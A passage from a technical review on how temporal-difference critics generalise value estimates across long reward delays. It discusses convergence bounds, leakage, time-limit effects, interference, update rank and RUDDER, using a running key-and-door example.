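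They considered a linear critic for a process that runs forever with a discount factor below 1, trained on states in the order in which the process visits them. Under these conditions the weights converge with probability 1. The bound needs only a few lines. Let $T$ be the operation that replaces each estimate by its average TD target, and let $\Pi$ be the operation that finds the closest function the critic can represent. The true value $v$ satisfies $v = Tv$, and the TD solution satisfies $\hat v = \Pi T \hat v$. Applying $T$ to two functions shrinks the distance between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$, and $\Pi$ never increases a distance. It follows that

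$$\lVert \hat v - \Pi v \rVert = \lVert \Pi T \hat v - \Pi T v \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert \hat v - v \rVert$$

Write $e$ for the error of the TD solution, $\lVert \hat v - v \rVert$, and $b$ for the error of the best fit, $\lVert \Pi v - v \rVert$. The triangle inequality gives $e \le \gamma e + b$, and hence

$$e \le \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The error of the best fit is also at right angles to everything the critic can represent, so Pythagoras's theorem applies. Then $e^2 \le \gamma^2 e^2 + b^2$, and

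$$e \le \frac{b}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) points out that the second, much tighter bound appears only in a footnote of the 1997 paper. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the TD solution's error can be up to 100 times that of the best fit under the first bound, and up to about 7 times under the second. At $\gamma = 1$, both bounds become infinite.

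If the critic can represent the true values exactly, then $b = 0$ and the TD solution has no error either, so sharing features causes no lasting error. But discounting makes a good fit harder, because a critic with one weight for the key and one for the door can't represent a value that rises gradually towards the reward.

The bounds also apply only to an average over states. In a 100-step episode, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 allows an error of 0.5 at a single step, which could be the step after the agent takes the key. Because the bounds are upper limits, a large factor in them doesn't show that any critic's error is that large.

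There is no such guarantee for non-linear critics. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a non-linear critic for which TD learning diverges, although they called their example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether this can also happen with neural networks.

### When an update moves its own target

The proof requires training on states in the order the agent visits them, and a critic with a single weight $w$ shows why. Suppose one feature has the value 1 in an early state and 2 in the next state, and all rewards are 0, so the true values are 0. If $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the early state is 1.98 and the TD error is 0.98. An update with a step size of 0.1 raises $w$ to about 1.10. This moves the early estimate closer to the old target, but it also raises the later estimate, so the target rises to about 2.17 and the error grows to about 1.08. If training uses only this transition,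 $w$ grows without limit.

If training also uses the next transition, from the later state to the end of the episode, the weight shrinks to its correct value of 0. The error on that transition is $-2w$, and the feature value of 2 doubles its effect on the weight. Together, the two updates change the weight in proportion to $0.98w - 4w = -3.02w$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove more generally that linear TD learning converges if states appear in the data as often as the process visits them, and that it can diverge if the states are chosen in some other way.

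When values are stored in a table, TD passes information only from later states to earlier ones. The residual-gradient method in *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) adjusts the estimates on both sides of each transition, so in a corridor of states information also flows the wrong way, from early states to late ones, though more slowly by a factor of $\gamma$. Shared parameters can have a similar, unintended effect in ordinary TD learning. The overlap between two states is the same in both directions, so a critic that can carry a reward from step 100 to step 11 in one update can also carry an error from step 11 to step 100.

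### How a local error spreads

Penedones and colleagues studied when TD learning ends up with a larger error than the best fit. In one cause, which they call leakage propagation, bootstrapping spreads the critic's error from a small region to states that the critic could otherwise have valued correctly. They saw this in small mazes and then proved that it happens in a simple Markov chain.

The chain has states 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any state above 0, the agent moves one step away from 0 with probability $p < 1/2$ and one step towards it with probability $q = 1-p$. From 0 it always moves to 1. All rewards are 0, so every true value is 0. But a flaw in the critic fixes its estimate for state 0 at some positive number $c$. State 0 represents a state beside a wall that the critic can't distinguish from valuable states on the other side. The critic's estimates for all other states can take any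 value.

Monte Carlo training would set all of those to 0, because every observed return is 0. TD learning instead stops changing an estimate when it equals its average target:

$$V(s) = \gamma\,[\,p\,V(s+1) + q\,V(s-1)\,]$$

Substituting $V(s) = c\,r^s$ gives a quadratic equation, $p\gamma r^2 - r + q\gamma = 0$. One of its solutions is greater than 1 and would make the estimates grow without limit, which can't happen if they start out bounded. The other is

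$$r = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4pq\gamma^2}}{2p\gamma}$$

This number lies between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks by the same factor with every step away from state 0. The number approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The table below uses $p = 0.4$. Its third column compares the root-mean-square error of the TD solution with that of the best fit, and its last column gives the return at step 11 in the key-and-door task.

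| γ | Error left after 10 steps | TD error relative to best fit | Tighter bound | Looser bound | Return at step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 | less than 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 64% | 2.2 | 7.1 | 100 | 0.41 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 2.4 | 22 | 1,000 | 0.91 |

Long delays need a discount factor close to 1, which also makes errors spread furthest. In this chain, though, the total error is much smaller than the bounds allow. Penedones and colleagues also show that leakage can't be predicted from the proof of the bounds. They replace $T$ with an operation that multiplies each state's own estimate by $\gamma$. This operation satisfies every condition the proof uses, yet the error stays at state 0.

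Leakage is worse when the agent is more likely to move towards the flawed state. At $p = 0$ it always does, as in an episode that leads straight to the door, and $r$ equals $\gamma$. If training can't remove an error in the critic's estimate at the door, one-step TD passes 41 percent of that error back to step 11 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and all of it at $\gamma = 1$.

When bridging relies on a shared feature, an error in that feature's value reaches every state with the feature at once and at full strength. In the chain, states 1 and above have free estimates and share nothing with state 0, so the error reaches them only through bootstrapping and weakens with distance. A critic can have both problems. In the lamp example, the shared feature gives a false value to the state in which the lamp is briefly on, and bootstrapping would then pass part of this value to the states leading up to the switch.

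### Why TD accepts the spread

TD updates are not, in general, steps towards the minimum of any fixed measure of error, because the target moves along with the estimate. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, found an important exception. A policy is reversible if, in the long run, the agent makes every move from one state to another as often as the reverse move. For such policies, the average TD update is exactly a step of gradient descent on

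$$\gamma\,\lVert \hat v - v \rVert_{\text{Dir}}^2 + (1-\gamma)\,\lVert \hat v - v \rVert_{\mu}^2$$

The second term is the ordinary mean squared error, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. The first is the Dirichlet norm. If $f$ is the error $\hat v - v$, the squared norm is half the average squared change in $f$ from one step to the next:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\,(f(S_{t+1}) - f(S_t))^2\,\big]$$

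The average covers all the moves the agent makes in the long run. This term penalises differences in error between neighbouring states, so it's 0 if every estimate is wrong by the same amount.

The gradient of the loss for a move from $s$ to $s'$ has one part for changing the estimate at $s$ and another for changing the estimate at $s'$, and TD uses only the first. The proof relies on the reverse moves being equally common. The two parts then have the same average, so leaving one out only halves the average gradient. This holds for any form of critic, including neural networks, although with a neural network the descent may end in a local minimum.

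Penedones and colleagues use this result to explain leakage in their chain, which is reversible. With state 0 fixed at $c$, the mean squared error is smallest if all other estimates are 0, and the Dirichlet term is smallest if they are all $c$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the Dirichlet term has 99 times the weight of the mean squared error, so the estimates fall only slowly from $c$ towards 0 with distance from state 0.

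The compromise has some benefit for the policy, which learns from differences between values, because TD weakens the false incentive next to the error, though it also spreads it over a large area. One step away from the flawed state, a critic trained on Monte Carlo targets values moving towards it $0.99c$ higher than moving away. With TD the difference is only $0.09c$, because the neighbouring estimates are too high as well. Ten steps away, the Monte Carlo critic values both directions equally, while the TD critic still values moving towards the flawed state about $0.06c$ higher. Ollivier proves a related result for $\gamma = 1$: if TD learning subtracts the average reward at each step, it minimises the mean squared error of the advantages of moving from one state to the next. This also requires a reversible policy.

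Few tasks with delayed reward satisfy the condition. In key and door, for example, the agent can't put the key back once it has picked it up, and the step number never goes down. Ollivier calls the condition restrictive and expects it to hold mainly in navigation tasks where the agent can undo any move. For policies that don't satisfy it, TD differs from gradient descent on the Dirichlet term by an amount that depends on the unknown true values. The two-term loss therefore explains leakage in the chain, but it doesn't prove that a critic for a task like key and door will make the same compromise.

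### The same observation with different amounts of time left

In an episode of fixed length, the value of a situation usually depends on how much time remains. Suppose an agent with the key searches for the door, finds it with probability 0.01 at each step, and receives the reward immediately. With $n$ steps left, the value of still searching is

$$v(n) = 1 - 0.99^n$$

This is 0.59 at step 11, with 89 steps left, 0.10 with 10 steps left and 0.01 with one. A critic that can't observe the time must again give one estimate for all of these states, and the training method determines which:

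| Training method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.38 |
| One-step TD, value 0 when time runs out | 0.59 |
| One-step TD, bootstrapping when time runs out | 1 |

The Monte Carlo estimate is the average return over all the steps spent searching. One-step TD settles at the share of episodes that succeed, as it did when 2 in 10 agents reached the door. That value happens to be right at step 11 but is 59 times too high at the last step.

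In the standard treatment of this problem, Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a time limit $T$ as a stack of $T$ copies of the environment, one for each time step, in which every action also moves the agent to the next copy. The full state includes the position in the stack. To an agent that can't observe this position, the end of the episode appears random, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. The chance of the episode ending in the first state appears to be $1/T$ per step if the agent stays there for the whole episode, and 0 if it always leaves at once. The critic can therefore be wrong again after each change of policy, even though the task has stayed the same.

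When the time limit is part of the task, they recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. One of their examples shows that better targets can't replace this input. An agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The best policy is to wait in A and jump at the last step. An agent that doesn't know the time can do no better than stay in A forever, even if it learns from complete returns.

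Pardo and colleagues also compared PPO agents with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard agent, which lacked this input, often kept up at first and fell behind later. They attribute this to the agent reaching the time limit more often as it improves, and then seeing different returns for states that look alike. At $\gamma = 1$, which preserves a delayed reward in full, the standard agent often diverged drastically. Most of these tasks give frequent rewards, so the results show that hiding the time harms learning, but they don't measure how well a critic handles delayed reward.

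A critic that takes the remaining time as an input can generalise correctly from late states to early ones, but it won't necessarily do so. Suppose the critic in the search example trains only on observed returns from the last ten steps. Without the time as an input, it predicts about 0.05 at step 11, because that is the average value near the end. With a weight on the number of steps left, it learns that each additional step adds almost 0.01 and predicts about 0.85. The true value is 0.59, because each additional step adds less than the one before, and the last ten steps are too few to show this.

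## Experiments on how value estimates spread between states

Only experiments can show how much two states overlap in a trained network and whether the overlap connects the right states. Several groups have measured this in small mazes and video games. None isolated generalisation across a long delay, but their results show what happens when a critic generalises between states that only look alike, and how training a critic on its own estimates changes the way it generalises.

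### Mazes where neighbouring points differ in value

Penedones and colleagues built mazes with sharp jumps in value between neighbouring points. An agent moves through an area of 400 by 300 units in steps of 20, in any of 360 directions, and can't cross walls. Circular zones with a radius of 10 give a reward of 30. The critic is a small neural network that receives only the agent's x and y coordinates. Two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall therefore give it almost the same input, even if the way round the wall is long.

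The policy was a fixed random walk, so the critic only had to predict its returns, with a discount factor of 0.99. The training data came from 100 walks of up to 2,000 steps, each from a random starting point. The researchers estimated the true values almost exactly by averaging the returns of another 1,000 simulated walks from every point of a grid. They ran each configuration with 20 random seeds.

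Both Monte Carlo and TD training made errors at the walls, where the network fitted the sudden change in value poorly. These errors stayed in narrow strips along the walls with Monte Carlo targets but filled whole corridors with TD learning. In an S-shaped maze with two reward zones, the TD critic overestimated the middle corridor, whose true value is close to 0, because value leaked in through both walls. In another maze, with two separate rooms and a reward in only one, the TD critic gave the room without a reward a positive value. It also undervalued the other room, which may be the same leak in the opposite direction.

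They then proved that this leakage must occur in their Markov chain. If the values had been stored in a table, TD learning would have converged to the true values, usually faster than Monte Carlo training.

A jump in value from one step to the next is harmless if the observations before and after it look different. Penedones and colleagues give the example of an agent that has just collected a large reward when the next one is far off. The value drops at once, but the critic can represent the drop if the observation also changes. Likewise, the value jumps when the agent takes the key in the key-and-door task, but this shouldn't cause leakage if the critic can detect the key.

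### Similar states that are many steps apart

Based on these results, Penedones and colleagues advised that the critic should not extrapolate between two states with very similar inputs if the policy takes many steps to get from one to the other. Its internal representation should therefore push them apart. States that directly follow each other can stay close together. If there is a large reward between them, the TD error is enough to separate their values.

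This is awkward for RUDDER, which attributes a critic's ability to bridge a delay to the same kind of pair, similar states many steps apart. The states at steps 11 and 100, both with the key in hand, are 89 steps apart, and a critic that generalised nothing between them could not bridge that delay.

The advice is right when two states separated by a long time also differ in value. In the mazes they often do, because the coordinates are a poor guide to how soon a random walk will reach a reward. A walk that starts on the wrong side of a wall rarely reaches it, so $p$ in the earlier formula is close to 1 on one side of the wall and close to 0 on the other. The RUDDER claim is right when the shared feature determines the return, as the key does when every agent reaches the door and there is no discounting.

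In many tasks, the critic should only partly share value estimates between early and late states. With discounting, for example, it would do best to share what it learns about the key and adjust the estimate for the remaining time.

The maze results don't contradict the claim in RUDDER, because the mazes contain nothing, such as a key, that the agent picks up early and keeps until the reward.

### Three ways to separate the states

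To test their advice, Penedones and colleagues split the network in two. The lower layers turned the coordinates into two numbers, called an embedding, and the upper layers estimated the value from the embedding. The researchers trained the lower layers first and then froze them, so that value learning could not change which states had similar embeddings.

The first test used an embedding designed by hand from the map to move the corridors of the S-shaped maze apart. The TD critic's estimates then changed sharply at the walls, the leakage disappeared and the mean squared error fell greatly. This result confirms the diagnosis, but designing the embedding by hand is no use as a general method because it requires knowing where the walls are.

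Another embedding came from a classifier trained to predict how many steps separate two states, without any information about rewards. The researchers drew pairs of states from the same walk, with short gaps more common than long ones, and divided the gaps into equally likely bins. With $K$ bins, the upper edge of bin $k$ is at

$$T_k = \frac{\ln(1 - k/K)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With four bins and $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the edges would be at about 29, 69 and 138 steps. Pairs from two different walks went into the last bin, on the assumption that such states are usually far apart. This embedding also tended to reduce the TD critic's error, but by less than the hand-made embedding did.

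This kind of classifier would put steps 11 and 100 of the key-and-door task in the third of four bins, so it would learn to tell them apart. Its embedding might still record whether the agent has the key. If the agent has the key in one state after step 10 but not in another, the two states must come from different episodes, so the key bit helps the classifier. An embedding can represent both the time and the key, and the value layers could then share one weight for the key across all time steps. This may not happen when the embedding has only two numbers, and nobody tested it in these mazes.

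The last remedy used successor features, which describe a state by what the agent will encounter after it. Here they were the discounted sums of the x and y coordinates along the rest of the walk. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but walks from them lead in different directions, so their successor features differ. The TD critic's error was again significantly lower with these features as the embedding.

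The successor features had to be learned from complete walks with Monte Carlo targets, because learning them with TD would have caused the same leakage in the features. Penedones and colleagues do not claim that these results extend to inputs such as images, where an embedding might discard information the critic needs.

### Similarity by shared future

Successor features go back to the successor representation, which Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced with a navigation task. Dayan's principle is that a critic should generalise between two states to the extent that the same states are likely to follow them. For a table, the representation of state $s$ is a list with one entry for every state $s'$:

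$$\Psi(s,s') = \mathrm{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[S_t = s'] \;\Big|\; S_0 = s\Big]$$

Each entry is the expected number of visits to $s'$ from now on, with later visits discounted. If $r(s')$ is the reward for being in $s'$, the value is a weighted sum of the entries:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} \Psi(s,s')\,r(s')$$

A linear critic with these entries as its features only has to learn the rewards, and it bridges a delay correctly. In the key-and-door task, let $s_L$ be the last state with the key. Nothing follows it, so its own list has a 1 for itself and 0 everywhere else. An update there changes a single weight, and by the overlap rule the estimate for any earlier state changes by

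$$\Delta V(s) = \alpha\,\delta\,\Psi(s, s_L)$$

Without discounting, $\Psi(s_{11}, s_L)$ is 1 if the agent has the key, and step 11 receives the whole update. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the entry is 0.41, which is the correct discount. If only 2 out of 10 agents with the key reach the door, the entry is 0.2, so the critic no longer overestimates the key by a factor of five. The entry is also correct for the first ten steps, where the key feature did not help. The agent reaches $s_L$ in half of all episodes, and the critic predicts 0.5.

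The critic now needs an accurate $\Psi$, and learning it involves the same delay. To learn that 2 in 10 agents with the key reach the door, the critic needs many complete episodes, and the outcomes vary as much as the returns did. If it learns $\Psi$ with one-step TD in a table, the information moves back one step per episode. But learning $\Psi$ doesn't require a reward. An agent can learn where its actions lead before it has ever been rewarded at the door, and once it is, one update changes every early estimate by the right proportion. $\Psi$ also depends on the policy, so it goes out of date as the agent improves. Penedones and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the policy fixed.

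### Extending the value function only where it holds up

One can let the critic generalise freely and then check the result, instead of changing which states look alike. Boyan and Moore (1995) proposed this in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* after finding that unchecked generalisation often failed in very simple tasks.

The experiments used costs instead of rewards, so the value of a state was the lowest total cost of reaching a goal from it. In the simplest task, an agent crosses a unit square in steps of 0.05, each costing 0.5, to reach a goal in the upper right corner. The true value at $(x, y)$ is $20 - 10x - 10y$, a sloping plane. The learning method repeatedly calculated one-step targets for a sample of states and fitted a function to those targets.

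Linear regression needed more than 500 rounds to find the optimal policy, which Boyan and Moore attribute to luck. Quadratic regression diverged because it fits the intermediate functions poorly, although a quadratic can represent the final plane exactly. After a few rounds, the correct function is flat over most of the square and drops to 0 near the goal. To fit both parts, the quadratic predicts too low a cost in the corner opposite the goal. In the next round of targets, moving away from the goal then appears to lower the cost, and the error grows until the policy is the opposite of optimal. The convergence proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy doesn't cover this case, because the states are a random sample and the policy changes in every round.

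More flexible functions were not safe either:

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Local weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | lucky | diverged | converged | lucky |
| Square with costly puddles | not reported | not reported | diverged | diverged |
| Car that must build up speed to climb a hill | not reported | not reported | converged | diverged |

In the square with puddles, local weighted regression could fit the true costs almost perfectly, and still diverged.

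Boyan and Moore's solution, Grow-Support, trains the value function only on states whose costs it has confirmed, beginning with the goal. In each round, it fits the function to these states and then tests every other sample state. The test tries each action from the state and then follows the current policy in a simulator, a procedure called a rollout. If the agent reaches the goal for no more than the predicted cost plus a small margin, the state joins the training set with the cost of that path. A wrong extrapolation fails the test, so it never becomes a target for other states.

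In the empty square, the confirmed set grew from 4 states to 12, and then to all 256 in the third round. The far corner is 40 steps from the goal, so a method that worked back one step at a time would have needed about 40 rounds. With puddles, the set had 213 states after two rounds and 253 after five. In the car task, the set had 206 states after 14 rounds, and the 50 that never joined were near a sudden jump in the true cost. Extrapolation worked where costs changed smoothly and failed at the jump. It had failed in much the same way at the walls in the mazes, but here the failures didn't spread.

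These are some of the clearest results for correct generalisation from states near a goal to distant ones, because a rollout tested each extension. But the conditions were easy. Every step gives a negative reward, so feedback isn't delayed until the end. The tasks are deterministic, and the method needs a simulator that can start from any state. If only 2 in 10 agents with the key reach the door, a single rollout can't confirm an estimate of 0.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 16 rollouts, and with that many the critic could just as well train on their returns.

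Sutton (1995), in a reply also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, presented successful examples that used sparse coarse coding, in which each state activates a few of many features and so shares features with near neighbours and almost no other states. Bengio and colleagues remark that such sparse methods behave more like tables and need more updates to converge. A critic built this way could still bridge a delay if one of its features represented only the key, but not if every feature also depended on the agent's position.

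### How far an update reaches in Atari games

Critics generalised too much in the mazes and control tasks, but Bengio and colleagues found that in Atari games, critics that learn from their own estimates generalise too little.

The experiments used three games, MsPacman, Asterix and Seaquest, with ten runs each. They measured how much an update on one state changed the TD loss at states up to 30 steps before and after it in the recorded play. For comparison, some networks learned from fixed targets taken from an expert agent: its observed returns, its value estimates, or one-step targets calculated from its frozen estimates. With all three kinds of fixed target, an update tended to reduce the loss at neighbouring states as well, especially within about ten steps.

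With Q-learning, where the network's own estimates serve as targets, the effect was more than ten times smaller and fell off faster with distance. With some optimisers it was slightly negative, meaning that an update at one state made the estimates at neighbouring states slightly worse. The effect was somewhat larger in networks that learned from scratch while playing than in those that learned from the expert's recordings.

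The generalisation disappeared when the targets came from a critic that was still learning. One-step targets alone did not cause this, because when they were computed from the expert's frozen estimates, an update had nearly the same effect as when the network copied the expert's values directly.

Less bootstrapping also helped updates generalise to nearby states. In MsPacman, Bengio and colleagues compared the gradients at an updated state with those at its neighbours for several values of $\lambda$, where a higher value means less bootstrapping. The closer $\lambda$ was to 1, the more similar the gradients were and the more an update reduced the loss at neighbouring states.

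This evidence has two weaknesses for bridging. First, 30 steps is only a third of the delay in the key-and-door task, and frames that close together share most of what is on the screen. A rapid decline over 30 steps is therefore little evidence about two distant states that share one important feature. Second, the measure is TD loss. If an update raises two successive estimates by the same amount $c$, the TD error changes by only $(\gamma - 1)c$, or 1 percent of $c$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. When the weight for the key increases, all estimates from step 11 onwards rise together, so measuring TD loss would miss nearly all of the bridge.

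### Errors with opposite signs

Bengio and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the signs of the TD errors. Their example is a run of states with no rewards or discounting, and with an overlap close to 1 between every pair. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, every TD error is +1, and an update at any state moves all the others in the right direction. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate between +1 and −1, so an update at any state moves half of the estimates in the wrong direction.

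A critic that bootstraps computes each target from an estimate that changes during training, so neighbouring errors can keep changing sign, whereas a regression network has fixed targets and its errors settle as it learns. To test for this, Bengio and colleagues trained DQN agents of different sizes on MsPacman and measured how often the sign of the TD error varied within windows of five steps. Agents with both large overlap and frequent sign changes scored much worse. A much smaller learning rate reduced the damage but required many more updates.

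This supports one part of the explanation, that large overlap is harmful when neighbouring errors disagree. It doesn't show that disagreement makes the overlap shrink. Across the runs, networks with more overlap tended to have more sign changes, with a correlation of 0.71. Bengio and colleagues suspect that the two reinforce each other, but their analysis of how one update changes the overlap relies on several approximations, and they concede that a full account "remains elusive".

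They also tested whether less overlap goes with worse generalisation to new situations. Their agents had up to 20 steps to uncover a masked photograph piece by piece and classify it, and were tested on photographs that were not in the training set. With enough training data, TD networks with less overlap tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance, while image classifiers showed the reverse. When they pooled all amounts of training data, the relationship for TD networks was too weak to show a clear trend, and the amount of data accounted for most of the gap.

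In the TD experiments, larger networks had less overlap between states than smaller ones. If this trend continued, a bigger critic would generalise less from late states to early ones. But the experiments date from 2020 and used networks that were small even for that time, so extending the trend to critics thousands of times larger would be a guess.

### What frozen targets do to the key

In the key-and-door task, bootstrapping can weaken the link between late and early states in another way. Many critics, including the DQN agents that Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite, take their targets from a frozen copy of the network. In one variant that Bengio and colleagues examined, the copy changes only every 10,000 updates.

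Suppose the linear critic with one feature for the key and one for the door trains on successful episodes, with no discounting. Both weights start at 0, and the critic fits its targets completely before the frozen copy is updated. In the first round, the target is 1 at the door but 0 at each of the 89 steps from 11 to 99, because the frozen copy still predicts 0 everywhere. An early update at the door may raise the weight for the key, but updates at the other 89 states then lower it again. The only exact fit is a weight of 0 for the key and 1 for the door, so the critic ends the round assigning no value to the key.

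In the second round, the target at step 99 rises to 1, and the other 88 steps still have targets of 0. The best weight for the key is their average, 1/89. After $n$ rounds it is

$$w_{\text{key}} = 1 - (88/89)^{\,n-1}$$

A table that trains on the same targets passes the reward back exactly one step per round:

| Round | Table's estimate at step 11 | Estimate with key and door features |
|---|---|---|
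| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 62 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.89 |

The shared feature still raises the value estimate at step 11 partway towards the reward early on, but after 90 rounds the critic with the better features is still inexact, while the table's estimates are exact. With Monte Carlo targets, the same critic would reach the correct weight of 1 in a single round.

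Without the frozen copy, the problem disappears in this example, because the TD errors at steps 11 to 98 stay at 0 and don't counteract the change. The reward at the door alone then determines how fast the weight for the key rises. In practice, the effect of the delay in the targets depends on how completely the network fits them before they change, and a deep network usually fits them only partly. But even with a partial fit, the early states, which far outnumber the last one, train the critic to give the key no weight.

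### Networks that update almost like a table

In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) measured changes in the value estimates themselves, so the results would show a rise shared by many states. Lyle took a sample of states from an agent's experience, made one training update on one of them, and recorded how much the estimates for all of them changed. Repeating this for every state gives a matrix with one row per update. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state, only the diagonal is non-zero and the matrix has full rank. If the critic has a single parameter, all the rows are multiples of one another and the rank is 1. Lyle calls the number of singular values above a small threshold the update rank. A high update rank means the network adjusts each state separately, while a low one means its updates affect many states in the same way.

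On Atari games with frequent rewards, training made DQN networks generalise less between states than they did with random weights. Their update rank started low, but after about 5 million frames it had risen well above that of an untrained network. Their update matrices also had a strong diagonal, like those of a tabular critic.

Lyle derives a reason for this from TD learning in a table. Let $e$ be the current error of all the estimates, and let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. With very small steps, average TD updates change the error at a rate of $-(I - \gamma P)e$. If $e$ is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$, so that $Pe = \kappa e$, it shrinks in proportion to

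$$e^{-(1-\gamma\kappa)\,t}$$

When $\gamma = 0.99$, an error that is the same in every state ($\kappa = 1$) shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while an error that flips sign with every step ($\kappa = -1$) shrinks at a rate of 1.99. Monte Carlo training reduces all errors at a rate of 1. TD therefore learns sharp local differences in value quickly and the overall level very slowly, even though a network could generalise the overall level most easily. By the time the targets contain the overall level, the network has already adapted to telling neighbouring states apart.

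Lyle trained networks first on rapidly oscillating functions and then on the values of a simple control task, to test whether such a start does lasting harm. Afterwards, the networks interpolated badly between the training states.

The formula requires a transition matrix with a full set of eigenvectors. In a task like key and door, where the step number always rises and the episode ends, the matrix has too few, and a reward travels back step by step as described earlier. The concern still applies, because the one-step targets early in training are also sharp, with a 1 at the door and 0 everywhere before it.

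Lyle's results on games without any reward may be the most relevant to delayed reward. Networks trained on these games kept a low update rank throughout. A task with one reward at the end is like these games until the agent first succeeds, so its critic may still be generalising broadly when the first reward arrives, which would favour bridging. But Lyle also found that networks without an early reward signal had more trouble telling states apart later, so such a critic might not distinguish states where the agent holds the key from states where it doesn't.

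A high update rank doesn't rule out a bridge, either. A critic could have one feature for each of the 90 states from step 11 to the door, plus a feature for the key that all 90 states share. An update at the door then raises the estimate at step 11 by half as much as the estimate at the door, which is a strong bridge. The matrix of overlaps between the 90 states has one eigenvalue of 91 and 89 eigenvalues of 1, so the update rank is either 1 or 90, depending on the threshold. The rank counts the different patterns in the updates, and one strong pattern across the whole episode can coexist with many local ones.

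*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from the same measurements on C51, an agent that predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead of a single average return. C51 trains with a classification loss, so switching to that loss was not enough to prevent the effect in the Atari networks of the time.

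They also compared critics with policies on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. One of their agents used separate networks for the critic and the policy. The critic had the highest update rank early in training, and in several games the policy network's rank was much lower than that of a network shared between the two tasks. This suggests that the TD targets cause the narrow updates, since the policy saw the same games but did not train on those targets. Because these results come from actor-critic agents, they are more relevant than the DQN results to A3C, the other example in RUDDER.

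Lyle and colleagues recovered some of the lost generalisation by training a new network to copy a finished one. On Atari, the copies chose more consistent actions when noise was added to the screen. On ProcGen, the new networks copied only the policies. The paper reports significant gains on new levels in five games, while Lyle's thesis describes a slight improvement in most games, mixed results where the original gap was large, and no improvement in a maze game. Copying can't speed up learning from a delayed reward, because the original network must learn to act before it can be copied.

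## Tasks built to test credit over long delays

Researchers built most tasks with long delays to test an alternative to the ordinary critic. They rarely discuss which features early and late states share, and so whether a critic could have generalised from late states to early ones. Readers can usually work this out from the design of the task, and the baseline results then give some idea of how a growing delay affects a critic.

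### How RUDDER moves the reward

RUDDER replaces the delayed reward with an immediate one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first train a network on complete episodes to predict, at every step, the return of the whole episode. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information over many steps. RUDDER then subtracts each prediction from the next and gives the agent the difference as its reward for that step.

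In the key-and-door task, where the agent takes the key half the time, a perfect network predicts a return of 0.5 until step 10, then 1 if the agent took the key or 0 if it left it. The agent therefore receives 0.5 at the start, +0.5 for taking the key or −0.5 for leaving it, and nothing at the door. If the predictions are imperfect, a correction at the end makes the total equal the original return, so the best policy stays the same.

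Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that no expected reward remains in the future exactly when the average payment is the change in action value:

$$\mathrm{E}[R_{t+1} \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t] = q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - q^{\pi}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Here $q^{\pi}$ is defined using the original, delayed reward. In this example, the redistributed rewards equal a perfect critic's TD errors, apart from the 0.5 at the start. RUDDER computes them using a network with memory of the episode, whereas an ordinary critic has to rely on the current state.

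### Three tasks with tables

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three artificial tasks in which early actions determine a late reward. In Grid World, the agent can walk to a bomb and defuse it, which gives a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability 0.5. Each step towards the bomb gives a small negative reward, and each step away gives a small positive one. In The Choice, the agent picks one of two subtrees and then moves through it at random. Each node adds a fixed amount to a total that the agent receives at the end. In Trace-Back, starting with a move up and then right gives a reward of -50 at step 2 and 150 at step 20, while any other start gives 50 at step 2 and nothing later.

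The measure was the median number of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed to reach 90 percent of the best possible return. RUDDER was significantly faster than TD learning with $\lambda = 0.9$ on all three tasks, and faster than Monte Carlo learning on the two tasks that included it, with a lead that grew as the delay increased.

All the baselines that learned values stored them in tables, so none of them could generalise from late states to early ones. RUDDER also stored its action values in a table, but its rewards came from an LSTM, which can generalise between episodes. The experiment therefore compares tabular methods with a tabular method whose rewards come from a neural network, and it provides no evidence about neural critics.

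A critic with suitable features could have generalised from late states to early ones in all three tasks. If the last state and action determine the expected final reward, as the theory behind RUDDER assumes, the last state must contain information about what the agent did to earn that reward. In Grid World this is whether the agent has visited the bomb, in The Choice it is the running total, and in Trace-Back it is whether the agent opened with up and right. The states between those actions and the end of the episode must contain the same information.

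Suppose a critic for Trace-Back has a single feature for the correct opening and a step size of 0.1. The penalised second move has a higher estimated return than the alternatives once the critic predicts more than 100 from the later reward. This takes 11 successful episodes, whether the reward comes at step 20 or step 2,000.

### Delayed rewards in Atari games

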